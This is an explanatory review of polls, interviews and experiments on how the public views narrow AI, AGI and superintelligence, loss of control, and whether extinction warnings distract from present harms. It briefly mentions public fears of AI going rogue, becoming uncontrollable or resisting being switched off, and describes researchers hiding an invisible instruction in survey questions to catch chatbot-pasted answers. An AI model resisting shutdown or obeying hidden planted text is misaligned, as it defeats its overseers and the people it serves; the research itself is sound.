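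The Sentience Institute reports that 27 percent of Americans in 2023 trusted the creators of an AI to maintain control of "all current and future versions" of it. This is a high standard. Someone who is sure that OpenAI can switch off ChatGPT, but has no idea what it will have built by 2060, could not honestly answer yes. The result shows that most people lack complete confidence in the creators' control, but not whether their doubts begin with current AI or only with later versions.

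In a University of Wisconsin survey, *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) asked 2,519 American adults in October 2025 about the AI systems that people use now. While 41.5 percent at least somewhat agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", 33 percent disagreed and the rest took neither side. Only 22 percent thought that such systems can make the right decisions without human supervision.

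If people thought that present AI is obedient and superintelligence would not be, far more of them should have agreed with the first statement. But people may have disagreed with it for several reasons. Some may have been thinking of a chatbot that invents a court case nobody asked for, which is a nuisance but very different from a machine that resists its operators.

People are much more confident when polls ask about personal control. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026) reported that 79 percent of voters felt that they controlled technology and 20 percent that it controlled them, figures that had hardly changed in nearly 30 years. In the AI Policy Institute's poll from the same week, about four in five respondents agreed that people were at serious risk of losing control of AI. These views are compatible, because a woman can put her phone in a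 drawer whenever she likes and still doubt that anybody could stop an AI that runs the power grid. A poll that asks about "control" without saying who controls what will record some mixture of the two views.

No survey has asked the same control question about a narrow system, an AGI and a superintelligence. The Swedish survey shows why separate questions would help. In it, 66 percent of respondents said AI would not lead to superintelligent machines "that become impossible for humans to control". That figure combines people who think nobody will ever build a superintelligence with people who expect one and think humans will control it, and only the second group has expressed a belief about control.

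### Superintelligence among other worries

*Study Report*, a post by Travis M. on the website Clearer Thinking, describes an October 2025 study in which 403 Americans rated 16 possible concerns about AI in random order. Participants read at least a one-sentence definition of each concern, with superintelligence defined as AI that outperforms people in essentially all domains. Misinformation ranked highest, followed by scams and manipulation, then authoritarian control. All three scored clearly higher than superintelligence, though by a small margin, and also higher than the gradual handing over of important decisions to AI. Participants were at least somewhat concerned about everything on the list except the suffering of AI itself.

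This is evidence against the prediction that people rate higher categories as more dangerous, because narrow AI is enough to clone a voice for a scam or recognise faces in a crowd. The evidence is limited because the list mixed harms with abilities. Misinformation is bad by definition, but a superintelligence could also cure diseases, so people's concern about it depends on what they imagine it doing. The ratings also combine how bad something would be with how likely it seems, and misinformation may seem more likely because most people have already seen a fake video.

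People who worried about one item usually worried about the others. The average correlation between any two of the 16 items was 0.48, and a single factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. Fors Connolly and colleagues found something similar in Sweden. They sorted respondents statistically into three groups according to their expectations of AI. In the largest and most optimistic group, 11 percent expected uncontrollable superintelligence, 14 percent expected severe damage to democracy and 21 percent expected mass unemployment. In the second-largest group, the figures were 65, 69 and 70 percent.

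In these two surveys, opinions about superintelligence mostly follow opinions about AI in general. If people judged each category separately, many would probably fear superintelligence but be relaxed about everything before it, as Urban was. Part of the pattern in the Clearer Thinking study could come from a habit of giving similar answers to 16 similar questions in a row. That habit explains the Swedish result less well, because nearly all the optimists who said no to the three harms said yes to medical advances, and most also expected better living standards.

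A poll of American voters from early 2026 supports the same conclusion. Blue Rose Research (2026) found that 18 percent were optimistic about the long-term effect of AI on society, and 17 percent thought AI would be mostly beneficial if it became more intelligent than humans. The two questions had different answer options, but the prospect of superhuman AI does not seem to have reduced optimism much, because few voters were optimistic to begin with.

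Some people expect the worst even when a survey question names only "AI". *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Zhang and Dafoe had found in 2018 that people could also expect catastrophe from a machine with an undramatic name. In the 2023 AIMS supplement, 48 percent agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction. That figure excludes people with no opinion and comes from a statement that invited agreement, so the lower figure in Jain's poll does not show that fear has fallen since 2023.

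The belief that extinction is likely seems to have little effect on political priorities. Only 6 percent of the voters in Jain's poll named AI as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't give AI that priority. Some of these voters may think extinction is far off or impossible to prevent. Others may have picked "likely" without firmly believing it.

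### Comparisons that come close to changing only the label

In the Wisconsin survey, the same people rated the risks of "AI" and of "generative AI", described as a particular type of AI that creates new content. For risk to society, 48.6 percent gave AI one of the top two ratings, compared with 40.3 percent for generative AI. This looks like an effect of the narrower category, and it would fit the idea that people worry less when a system sounds limited.

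However, the descriptions of the two technologies also differed, and apparently so did the answer scales. The description of AI mentioned the military, law enforcement and technologies that can work without human supervision and replace people at many tasks, while generative AI was described as "a tool that can produce unique and original creations". In the published tables, the top two ratings are "mostly risky" and "very risky" for AI, but "very risky" and "extremely risky" for generative AI. A person with the same opinion of both could therefore count towards the AI figure but not the generative AI figure.

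The descriptions probably explain the result better than the scales alone. The scales would have lowered the figures for generative AI on every question, but the gap almost vanished when people judged the risk to themselves, at 24 percent for AI and 23 percent for generative AI. The descriptions fit this pattern because armies and police forces are more obviously a danger to society than to the person filling in the survey.

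In the AIMS supplement, 63 percent supported a ban on AGI that is smarter than humans, and 64 percent supported a global ban on data centres large enough to train "AI systems that are smarter than humans". Only the first statement used the term "AGI", so the similar support suggests that the term is not frightening in itself. However, the first statement would ban a kind of machine and the second a kind of building, and that difference could have hidden an effect of the term.

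No published experiment appears to have given people an identical description of an advanced AI under randomly chosen names, such as "AGI" and "superintelligence".

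## What people say in interviews and in their own words, 2021 to 2026

Interviews and open questions let people describe AI in their own terms, whereas polls about "superhuman AI" give them a category to react to. In studies published since 2024, none of the main themes matches narrow AI, AGI or superintelligence. People talk about how humanlike AI seems, what it does for them and who might misuse it. When they mention control, they usually mean what companies, governments and users do, and only occasionally a machine that nobody could stop.

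### Describing AI to a friend

Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues (2025), in *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, asked 330 Americans how they would describe AI to a friend, a question they borrowed from the British survey by Cave and colleagues. The participants came from Prolific and resembled the US population in age, sex, ethnicity and politics. The researchers used software to sort the answers by similarity of meaning into four groups:

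- 132 people described a system that analyses information and makes predictions.
- 81 described something that imitates people, for example by holding a conversation or giving emotional support.
- 76 described a force that could reshape jobs and society.
- 41 described an assistant that saves time.

These are aspects of AI more than kinds of it. One chatbot could fit all four, since it predicts words, talks like a person, threatens some jobs and saves its user time. The software also put every description into one of only four groups, so if a few people did distinguish narrow from general AI, their answers would have been hidden in the nearest group.

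Participants also rated their hope and fear from 0 to 10. People who saw AI as merely a tool for prediction were less hopeful than people who thought it could transform society. This is some evidence against the idea that a limited kind of AI reassures people, but it needs some caution because the paper describes its score as hope minus fear and prints a formula that subtracts hope from fear.

The setting also affects how people describe AI. *Welcome to the Brave New World* (2025) reports two national American surveys, one on AI at work and one on AI in everyday life. Workers emphasised efficiency and automation, while the general public named a variety of everyday technologies. People who trusted AI more also described it in warmer terms. Neither setting gives people much reason to mention superintelligence, and they might describe AI differently if a researcher asked what laboratories are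 trying to build.

Longer interviews give people more chance to bring up AGI themselves. *Reflection of Its Creators* (Jensen, Theofanos and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 25 members of the public and 20 AI experts, conducted by researchers mostly from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The interviewers had a list of questions but could change the order and follow up on what people said. They began by asking what people thought of when they heard "AI", and later asked what AI would be able to do in the future and how long that would take, which gave anyone who thought in terms of AGI an obvious opening to mention it.

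Humanness and ethics were central ideas for both the experts and the public. Jensen and colleagues use "humanness" to mean the traits that people think distinguish humans from other intelligent beings or machines. For example, someone might say that AI can write a condolence letter but cannot feel sorry. The two groups held similar views, though they expressed them slightly differently.

The sequence from narrow AI to general AI to superintelligence ranks systems by ability, not by how human they seem. A companion chatbot may seem very human but be very bad at accounting, and a superintelligence might outthink everyone without having any feelings. People who judge AI by how human it seems could therefore rank systems very differently from people who judge it by ability.

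The public group was small and unusually well educated. Jensen and colleagues report that 20 of the 25 members had at least a bachelor's degree and none was 60 or over. Such people are probably more likely than most to have come across the term AGI, yet the distinction did not become a central theme.

### What people picture when a pollster says "AI"

The results of two American polls from 2025 seem to conflict on whether the public likes AI. The polling firm Ipsos found that 42 percent of people agreed that AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks, and 41 percent disagreed. The Pew Research Center found that 50 percent were concerned about AI and 10 percent were excited.

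Second Raven tries to explain the difference in a newsletter article, *What Do People Really Think About AI?* On 30 October 2025, its researchers put the Ipsos statement to 500 American adults, a sample matched to the census. An AI interviewer then asked each person what they had pictured when they answered. Most had thought of tools such as ChatGPT or Gemini. Others had thought of virtual assistants, search algorithms, fitness trackers or medical tools, and some had imagined something abstract or futuristic that they didn't use.

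The kind of AI people pictured mattered less than whether they were thinking about individuals or society. About 64 percent had considered only what AI does for individuals, such as helping them find information. The other 36 percent had considered at least some effects on society, such as lost jobs or surveillance.

| What people considered | Share of sample | More benefits than drawbacks | Disagreed |
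|---|---|---|---|
| Only effects on individuals | about 64% | 62% | 10% |
| At least some effects on society | 36% | 31% | 39% |
| Everyone | 100% | 50% | 20% |

This can partly reconcile the polls. Ipsos asked about "products and services", which encourages people to think of things they use. A question about society should get a gloomier answer, and it does. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) reports that, in a survey of 5,023 adults that June, 57 percent rated AI's risks to society as high and 25 percent rated its benefits as high.

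The two polls also measured different things. Many people could think that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks and still tell Pew that they were more concerned than excited. A father may feel the same way about his daughter's driving licence, seeing more benefits than drawbacks but feeling more concerned than excited when she drives off.

This explanation does not account for the whole gap. Even among the people in Second Raven's poll who considered society, only 39 percent disagreed with the statement, slightly fewer than the 41 percent in the whole Ipsos sample. Differences in the samples or the answer options probably contributed as well.

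Second Raven also goes too far in claiming that what people had in mind entirely determined their answers. The interviewer asked for explanations only after people had answered, so some may have come up with their reasons afterwards. A better test would randomly assign half the participants to think about their own lives and half to think about society before they saw the statement.

If the finding holds up, it affects comparisons between categories. A question about "AI" may remind people of tools they use, such as a spelling checker. Nobody has used a superintelligence, so a question about it can hardly be about anything except society. Some of the extra worry about superintelligence could then come from thinking about society rather than personal use. No study has separated this effect from that of the category itself, but a pollster could do so by asking how AI and superintelligence would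 each affect society.

### Worries that nobody listed for them

Pew Research Center asked people who rated the risks of AI for society as high to give their main reason in their own words, and *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* sorts the answers into themes. The most common worry, at 27 percent, was that AI would erode human abilities and relationships, for instance by making people lazy or less able to think. Another 18 percent mentioned harm to accurate information, 17 percent people's ability to control AI, and 11 percent crime and other malicious uses.

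Only 57 percent of American adults rated the risks as high, so the 17 percent of that group who mentioned control make up about a tenth of all adults. That is still many people, given that nobody suggested the worry to them. More may share it, since Pew asked only for the main reason. Yet the example that Pew quotes, from a man in his sixties, is about politics. He wrote that "Society will be too slow to regulate and control AI", a worry that could apply even to a chatbot that obeyed every command.

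Pew's survey also asked people who rated the risks as low to explain why. Their reasons would be the most informative about whether people treat present AI as safe because it is narrow, but only 6 percent of adults gave that rating, and Pew had too few of their answers to analyse.

Other studies suggest why people feel at ease with AI. The optimists in the Second Raven study judged AI by whether it helped them more than it harmed them. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, a survey by Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), one participant called AI a great tool "as long as you are aware that it can make mistakes". Another thought it was unbiased and based on facts. These people cite usefulness, accuracy or their own care as reasons for feeling at ease, and none of them argues that a program can do little harm because it can do only one thing.

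Li and colleagues surveyed 960 Americans in August 2025. Each read one of 24 everyday stories about an imaginary chatbot called Waso. In one, a person cooking for a friend with a nut allergy asks Waso for recipes. Half the versions stopped there, and participants were asked what could go wrong. The other half also described the failure, in this case a recipe containing nuts, and participants were asked what might follow from it.

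Participants most often predicted poor-quality answers (28 percent) or invented information (27 percent). Before reading the stories, people explaining their opinion of AI's overall impact had mentioned job losses (13 percent), environmental damage (12 percent) and the loss of creativity or critical thinking (10 percent). After reading a story set in a kitchen or a courtroom, they named a much wider range of harms, including injury and legal trouble. The risks they named depended mainly on the setting. Participants who read the nut allergy story thought of bodily injury whether or not it mentioned the faulty recipe.

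AGI and superintelligence do not appear among the themes, but the study was unlikely to find them. A trivia night gives people little reason to think about human extinction. The researchers also started with an existing list of failures and harms, which they added to as they read, and it has no separate entry for AI takeover. Extinction falls under "loss of life", together with accidents and suicide, and alignment problems fall under a leftover category for generic failures. The published themes therefore would not show whether anyone wrote about machines taking over.

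Two people first coded a sample of the answers separately. If they agreed closely, one person coded the rest alone; otherwise both did. This makes the counts more dependable, but two coders can agree perfectly while using a list of categories that groups very different fears together.

Moreira and colleagues' study contains a similar puzzle. The researchers state in their abstract that the public fears AI getting out of control, yet this is not one of the five main themes in what people wrote. The most common theme was reduced employment, with 144 mentions, and the others were better social services, irresponsible use, higher productivity and misinformation. Some people did write that they feared AI becoming uncontrollable, including 15 of the most fearful white participants. Separately, the researchers had people choose between hopes and fears taken from interviews with prominent figures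 in AI. People may give a danger high priority when they see it on a list, even though few would have written it down themselves.

### Who people think is in control

Jensen and colleagues found that ethical discussions centred on AI as something that people make and use. On this view, if an AI does harm, a careless manufacturer or a malicious customer may be to blame. Answers in other studies mostly fit this view, but they differ on which people have the power.

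When Li and colleagues asked who should address the potential harms of generative AI, 49 percent of participants named governments or regulators and 47 percent named AI companies. About 30 percent wanted several groups to share the work. One participant who chose the companies explained, "They built it." Others wanted governments involved because they did not expect companies to make their tools safe without pressure.

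Some participants doubted that the right people would get the chance to act, although being asked who ought to act implied that somebody could. One imagined a council of scientists and programmers but thought that "the tech industry has free range to just run right over consumers". Many of the British respondents to Cave and colleagues' survey had felt similarly powerless.

Profit is a common explanation for the distrust. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) reports a poll of 1,087 American adults, who recorded spoken answers between 23 March and 3 April. A 75-year-old woman from New Jersey thought that many AI companies were trying to do good but might cut corners on safety because profit came first. A few people said, unprompted, that even the builders of AI do not seem to feel in control. That is closer to the fear of a runaway machine, although builders could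 also lose control to competitors, investors or customers.

Other people think the danger depends on who uses AI and how. A 52-year-old man from Ohio who enjoyed using AI told Slingshot Strategies that it could be very dangerous "in the wrong hands". Only 12 percent of Li and colleagues' participants named users among those who should deal with harms, but some described controlling the risk themselves. One person had asked AI for recipes before but would not do so for a guest with a nut allergy, because a mistake could be a matter of life and death.

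People also distinguish between AI that advises and AI that decides. In the Slingshot poll, people leaned against AI in war when asked about it in general, but more supported than opposed the US military using AI to process data and identify targets in Iran. Slingshot Strategies reports that they were separating AI as an analytical tool from AI as a decision-maker. This distinction resembles Morris and colleagues' scale of autonomy, which runs from tool to agent. People can draw it without having a view on how intelligent the system is.

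The question's wording may have contributed to that result. It described the military as having identified over 2,000 targets, at a pace impossible without AI, and did not mention mistakes or who checked the targets. Several people objected anyway, citing the bombing of a girls' school as evidence that AI targeting was already failing.

In a smaller number of answers, the danger is the machine itself. In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, a South Korean software engineer says that "Humanity has never dealt with something smarter than itself", which expresses the central idea of superintelligence without using the word. In Moreira and colleagues' study, 10 politically independent participants mentioned AI gaining consciousness. This is a different worry, because a machine could become conscious without becoming clever or disobedient.

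Closed questions produce a similar ranking. Americans surveyed in Anthropic (2026) said more often that they worried about criminal use, surveillance and terrorism than about AI "going rogue". These findings fit poorly with the prediction that people associate loss of control only with superintelligence, since many of their worries about control concern companies and uses of AI that already exist. But the open answers cannot show how many people would also expect a superintelligence to escape, because someone worried about surveillance may not mention that possibility.

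### Whether anyone could switch it off

Surveys find strong support for an off switch, but the open-ended studies reveal little about how people imagine it working. The interview questions from Jensen and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Slingshot do not mention shutdown, AGI or superintelligence.

The closest answers are about whether society can change course. When Slingshot asked about job losses, a small share of people felt that the process had gone too far to stop. They might still think that any company could turn off its own AI tomorrow, but expect companies not to because AI is cheaper than staff.

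A 62-year-old woman from Florida gave a different reason for pessimism. She opposed AI in war because in Hollywood films "it never ends well". People can apply the films' story of unstoppable machines to a targeting program without deciding whether the program is narrow or general.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reports an experiment on whether describing AI in human terms changes people's views. Participants say how far they agree that humans may be unable to turn AI systems off once these become "sufficiently advanced". They have to decide for themselves how advanced that is, so one participant might agree while thinking of a superintelligence in 2080 and another of next year's chatbot.

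Interviewers could learn more by asking who would switch the system off, how, and what might go wrong. Two people who tell a pollster that humans would stay in control may hold very different beliefs, because one imagines a plug in a wall and the other imagines thousands of copies running on rented computers. Asking the same questions about a chess program, a chatbot and a superintelligence could show whether people think control disappears at a particular category or depends on where the machine runs and who owns it.

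### Interviews at scale and the influence of the interviewer

Traditional interviews take so long that researchers rarely conduct more than a few dozen. In one week of December 2025, Anthropic used a version of Claude to interview 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries, with set questions and follow-ups adapted to each person's answers. Anthropic then used Claude to classify the responses, allowing several worries per person. The most common worries were unreliable answers from AI (27 percent), jobs and the economy (22 percent), and human autonomy and agency (22 percent).

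Anthropic's autonomy category hides differences between the concerns it covers, which include AI that makes decisions without oversight, people who become passive, and organisations that force others to use AI. Someone could therefore count towards the 22 percent without having encountered a machine that refuses to obey. Examples are a woman who has lost some control to her employer because it makes her use a chatbot, and a man who has lost the ability to write a letter without help.

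The sample is huge but far from representative, because everyone in it had a Claude account and chose to talk to an AI, which leaves out people who avoid the technology. Participants may also have been more polite about AI because an AI was asking, or more inclined to complain about errors because they had just seen one. Anthropic's researchers reviewed the quotations they published, but the company has an interest in how people see its product. Second Raven's sample was closer to the general population, though the company also used an AI interviewer and recommends the method in its article.

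Human interviewers and pollsters can lead people too. Slingshot Strategies told people that an AI executive had said AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, then asked how this made them feel. In response, 48 percent expressed fear or firm opposition to AI replacing jobs. Slingshot also quoted Elon Musk calling AI an existential risk, greater than nuclear warheads, before asking whether people trusted him to manage it. A majority did not. Slingshot reports that some people pointed out the contradiction of warning about AI while building it, but existential risk can't be counted as a subject they raised themselves, because the question had introduced it.

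An answer in someone's "own words" may now come from a chatbot. Li and colleagues stopped participants from pasting text into their answers. They also hid an instruction to mention a product called Nexis in small white type after each open question. A person would not see it, but anyone who copied the question into a chatbot would copy the instruction too. The researchers rejected every answer that contained the name. They acknowledge that such traps are not foolproof.

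## Whether warnings about extinction and superintelligence change concern about present harms, 2025 and 2026

Some critics argue that warning the public that superintelligence might end humanity draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, faked images and lost jobs. If they are right, the categories could change risk judgments even among people who never call present AI safe. Someone might worry less about a faulty hiring program because superintelligence sounded so much worse.

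### The charge that AGI is a distraction

Complaints about warnings of extinction and superintelligence are older than ChatGPT. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, an interviewee praised the "wonderful stories" in books by Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark, but added that a risk that is easy to talk about is not necessarily the greatest one. The journal Nature also criticized such warnings in a 2023 editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*: "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

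The AI Now Institute, a research institute critical of the technology industry, argued in 2025 that the promise of AGI gives governments an excuse "to sit on their hands" while existing systems affect their citizens. It also argued that warnings of extinction help the industry by portraying flawed products as all-powerful and encouraging an arms race with China. In its view, these warnings also reduce policy to a choice between speeding AI up and slowing it down, so nurses and parents, who know hospital wards and classrooms, lose influence to technical experts.

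In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) call claims about AGI a cover for abandoning "the current social contract". They cite, for example, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, who said people shouldn't worry about AI's emissions because AGI would solve climate change. They also think promises of AGI helped motivate a ten-year ban on state AI regulation that the US House of Representatives passed in 2025. Their description of ChatGPT as proficient at one thing, predicting words, has the same flaw as IBM's description of chat as a single task. But their accusation doesn't depend on that description, since a company could use AGI as an excuse even if it were about to build it.

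In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI companies with cigarette makers. From 1953, tobacco executives answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives instead advertise a hypothetical danger, which makes present harms look small and suggests that only its makers can control the technology. He points out that Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023 and then ignored it.

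Most of his evidence is about timing. He says that official documents, such as American ones from 2016, did not list the collapse of society among AI's risks, but that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was repeating the extinction warning by September 2023. A few months later, he says, she pushed to weaken the European Union's AI Act. This sequence fits his account but doesn't show that the warnings caused her to do so, since industry lobbying alone could have. The danger also wasn't new to governments. The White House had discussed fears of superintelligence in its 2016 report and given them little weight.

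### What the charge assumes

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set the argument out in steps. They attribute four effects to talk of existential risk:

1. It increases hype and investment in AI.
2. It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for regulating themselves.
3. It leads companies to steer public discussion towards future risks.
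4. It leads politicians to aim their proposals at future AI.

A further premise says that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts people from dealing with present harms.

Swoboda and colleagues find most of this unsupported. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT's success explains both the investment and the fear. They also doubt that a company would be sensible to frighten people to avoid regulation, because frightened voters may demand more of it. On legislation, they cite California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

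They concede that some distraction is possible. For example, a developer worried about bias might spend money cleaning its training data, which might do nothing to prevent an AI takeover. One author works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, so critics may want a more independent assessment.

These four effects are about companies and politicians. Warnings would make the public care less about present harms only if concern about one risk displaced concern about another. That could happen if people have a limited capacity for worry, but a frightening story about AI could instead make them more suspicious of everything AI does. In the surveys of 403 Americans and 1,026 Swedes, people who worried about one danger from AI usually worried about the others, but this correlation doesn't show how hearing a warning changes people's concerns.

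### Three experiments with news headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, directly tested whether warnings about existential risk draw concern away from present harms. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific, in samples balanced for sex and political ideology. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

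Participants were randomly assigned to four groups. One group saw five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second saw five about immediate harms, a third saw five about benefits, and the control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would differ in topic but not in writing style.

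Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and benefits. The first experiment asked how likely AI was to cause each problem "or be capable of causing" it. Hoes and Gilardi realised this wording might mix up how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, so the second experiment asked separately about likelihood within ten years and about impact. The third experiment asked all three questions.

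The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings, in points on each scale.

| What people rated | Scale | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–10 | not asked | not asked | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
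| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–10 | not asked | not asked | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Six of the seven figures in the last four rows are positive, whereas they should be negative if warnings of catastrophe displaced concern about present harms. But Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with so many tests some results will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, only three results in the table remained significant: the two increases on the five-point scale for existential harm, and the increase of 0.18 for immediate harm. The experiments therefore offer good evidence that warnings of catastrophe make people see AI as more capable of causing one, and weak evidence that the warnings also raise concern about present harms.

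The fall of 0.42 in the second experiment is the one result that supports the critics, and it narrowly missed significance after the correction. People who had read about extinction may have thought that a biased hiring program mattered less by comparison. But the effect did not reappear in the third experiment. By a calculation from the published figures, the true effect there was probably between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4. A simple average of the two experiments gives a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, so if people do compare the two harms, it changes their answers very little.

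In the third experiment, all the groups rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, including the people who had just read about existential threats. The question's ten-year limit probably contributed, because some people expect a catastrophe only after that. Participants also gave the two kinds of risk similar ratings for impact. This is odd, since almost any harm is small next to human extinction, and it suggests that people did not use the scale to compare harms strictly with one another.

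Participants read only a few headlines and answered soon after, so the experiments can't show what years of warnings would do. Because the control group read nothing, comparing it with the existential group shows what happens when people read an extra story about extinction. But an editor often has to choose between that story and one about bias, and if the story about bias never appears, readers may never learn about the harm.

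### Newspapers, funders and legislators

Hoes and Gilardi's participants could rate every danger at ten, but newspapers, foundations and parliaments have limited space, money and time. Institutions could therefore neglect present harms even if no individual stopped caring about them. In the University of Zurich's press release on the experiments, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes claims only that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" taking place at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to political agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

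Researchers would need to count stories to test the claim about media space. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compares coverage of AI risks in six countries and finds that priorities differ by country and, in the United States, between left-leaning and right-leaning outlets. A similar study that followed the same outlets over several years could show whether articles on discrimination became rarer when articles on extinction became more common. Even then, something else, such as the release of a new model, might have caused both changes.

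Swoboda and colleagues cite evidence that organisations working on AI ethics kept receiving money as concern about extinction grew. This counts against a collapse in their funding but doesn't rule out displacement, because they might have received more without the warnings.

The evidence on legislation is mostly examples, and there are some on each side. California's deepfake laws show that politicians can act on present harms while others talk about extinction. But in Kayser-Bril's account of the AI Act, a politician took up extinction and then backed weaker rules. Neither example can show what legislators would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction.

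Voters, at least, do not seem to demand that politicians choose between present and future AI harms. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) asked American voters when an AI company should face major fines or penalties. Seventy percent said it should if its AI convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide, and 69 percent if an AI system went rogue and shut down a power plant. Support was lower for a major error in a legal case (58 percent) and for incorrect study help (43 percent), so support seems to have depended more on how serious the harm was than on whether that kind of harm had already happened. Their employer, the Institute for Family Studies, campaigns against federal limits on state AI laws, though some respondents complained that the survey favoured the industry.

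Most of this evidence concerns warnings, but Hanna and Bender, like the AI Now Institute, object at least as much to promises, such as Schmidt's claim about the climate. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about AI's benefits come closest to testing the effect of such promises, but reading that AI is useful differs from hearing that AGI will soon solve a present problem.

### Which warnings make people act

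A person who believes that AI might cause human extinction may still do nothing about it, because she thinks she has no influence or that her rent is more urgent. In January 2026, Blue Rose Research found that AI ranked only 29th among 39 political issues, although its importance to voters had risen more than any other issue's over the previous year.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tried to find out which warnings would move people to sign a petition or contact a representative. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they surveyed 1,063 Americans using 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages. Choosing between messages forces people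 to set priorities, which rating each message separately would not.

Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and those about children also did very well. Existential risk scored lowest and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The paper's abstract slightly overstates this result by calling existential risk the weakest theme "across all demographics".

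Three messages are a small sample for a theme. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, did so badly that it lowered the whole theme's score. People picked the other mental health messages as best about as often as worst. A better-written message about extinction might have raised that theme's score too. The scores are also relative, so extinction's last place doesn't mean that its messages affected nobody.

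Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three reasons why messages about extinction do poorly: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They acknowledge that no experiment has tested these explanations for AI. Avoiding reminders of death can't fully explain the result, because messages about weapons of mass destruction also concern mass death and did better.

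The authors work for the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and Blue State, and want to mobilise the public in favour of regulation. They take the risk of extinction seriously, so they had little reason to want warnings about it to fail. But they had reason to welcome the result, because it supports their recommended strategy of building pressure over everyday harms and using that pressure to win rules that also reduce catastrophic risk.

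A British trial had similar results for extinction but not for jobs. The forum post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that the research group Social Change Lab had 3,467 adults read about different harms in March 2026 and measured their willingness to act. On an index where environmental harms scored 100, jobs scored 58 and extinction 14. Over a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups suggest why jobs might score lower on willingness to act. People in those groups cared deeply about jobs but often saw retraining as their own responsibility rather than a political matter.

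The post also compares PauseAI's largest protest against extinction risk, which drew about 300 people in London, with a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, which collected more than 1,800 signatures. The comparison is poor because signing a petition takes much less effort than travelling to a protest. As a counterexample, the post cites a three-person team from the campaign group ControlAI that used warnings about extinction to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures publicly. Warnings that do little to mobilise the public may still persuade legislators, who can act on them directly.

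### Before and after a talk at Harvard

A longer argument can change what people believe about extinction, at least among those who choose to listen. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book on superintelligence he co-wrote. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end.

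About 180 people attended, and 89 could be matched across both surveys. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming companies proceeded largely unimpeded. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 left them unchanged. The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 93 to 96 percent.

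The talk had the most effect on newcomers. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Ten people are too few to show that experts react differently, though a difference would make sense if they had already heard most of the arguments.

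This was an unusual audience. Before Soares spoke, the median answer was around 50 percent, compared with 5 percent among AI researchers asked a similar question in a 2023 survey. People had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and about half of them are missing from the results. Those who stayed may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, even in an anonymous poll. Soares was also an author of the study, so he was helping to measure how persuasive his own talk was. The study had no comparison group that heard a different talk, and nobody asked the audience again a month later.

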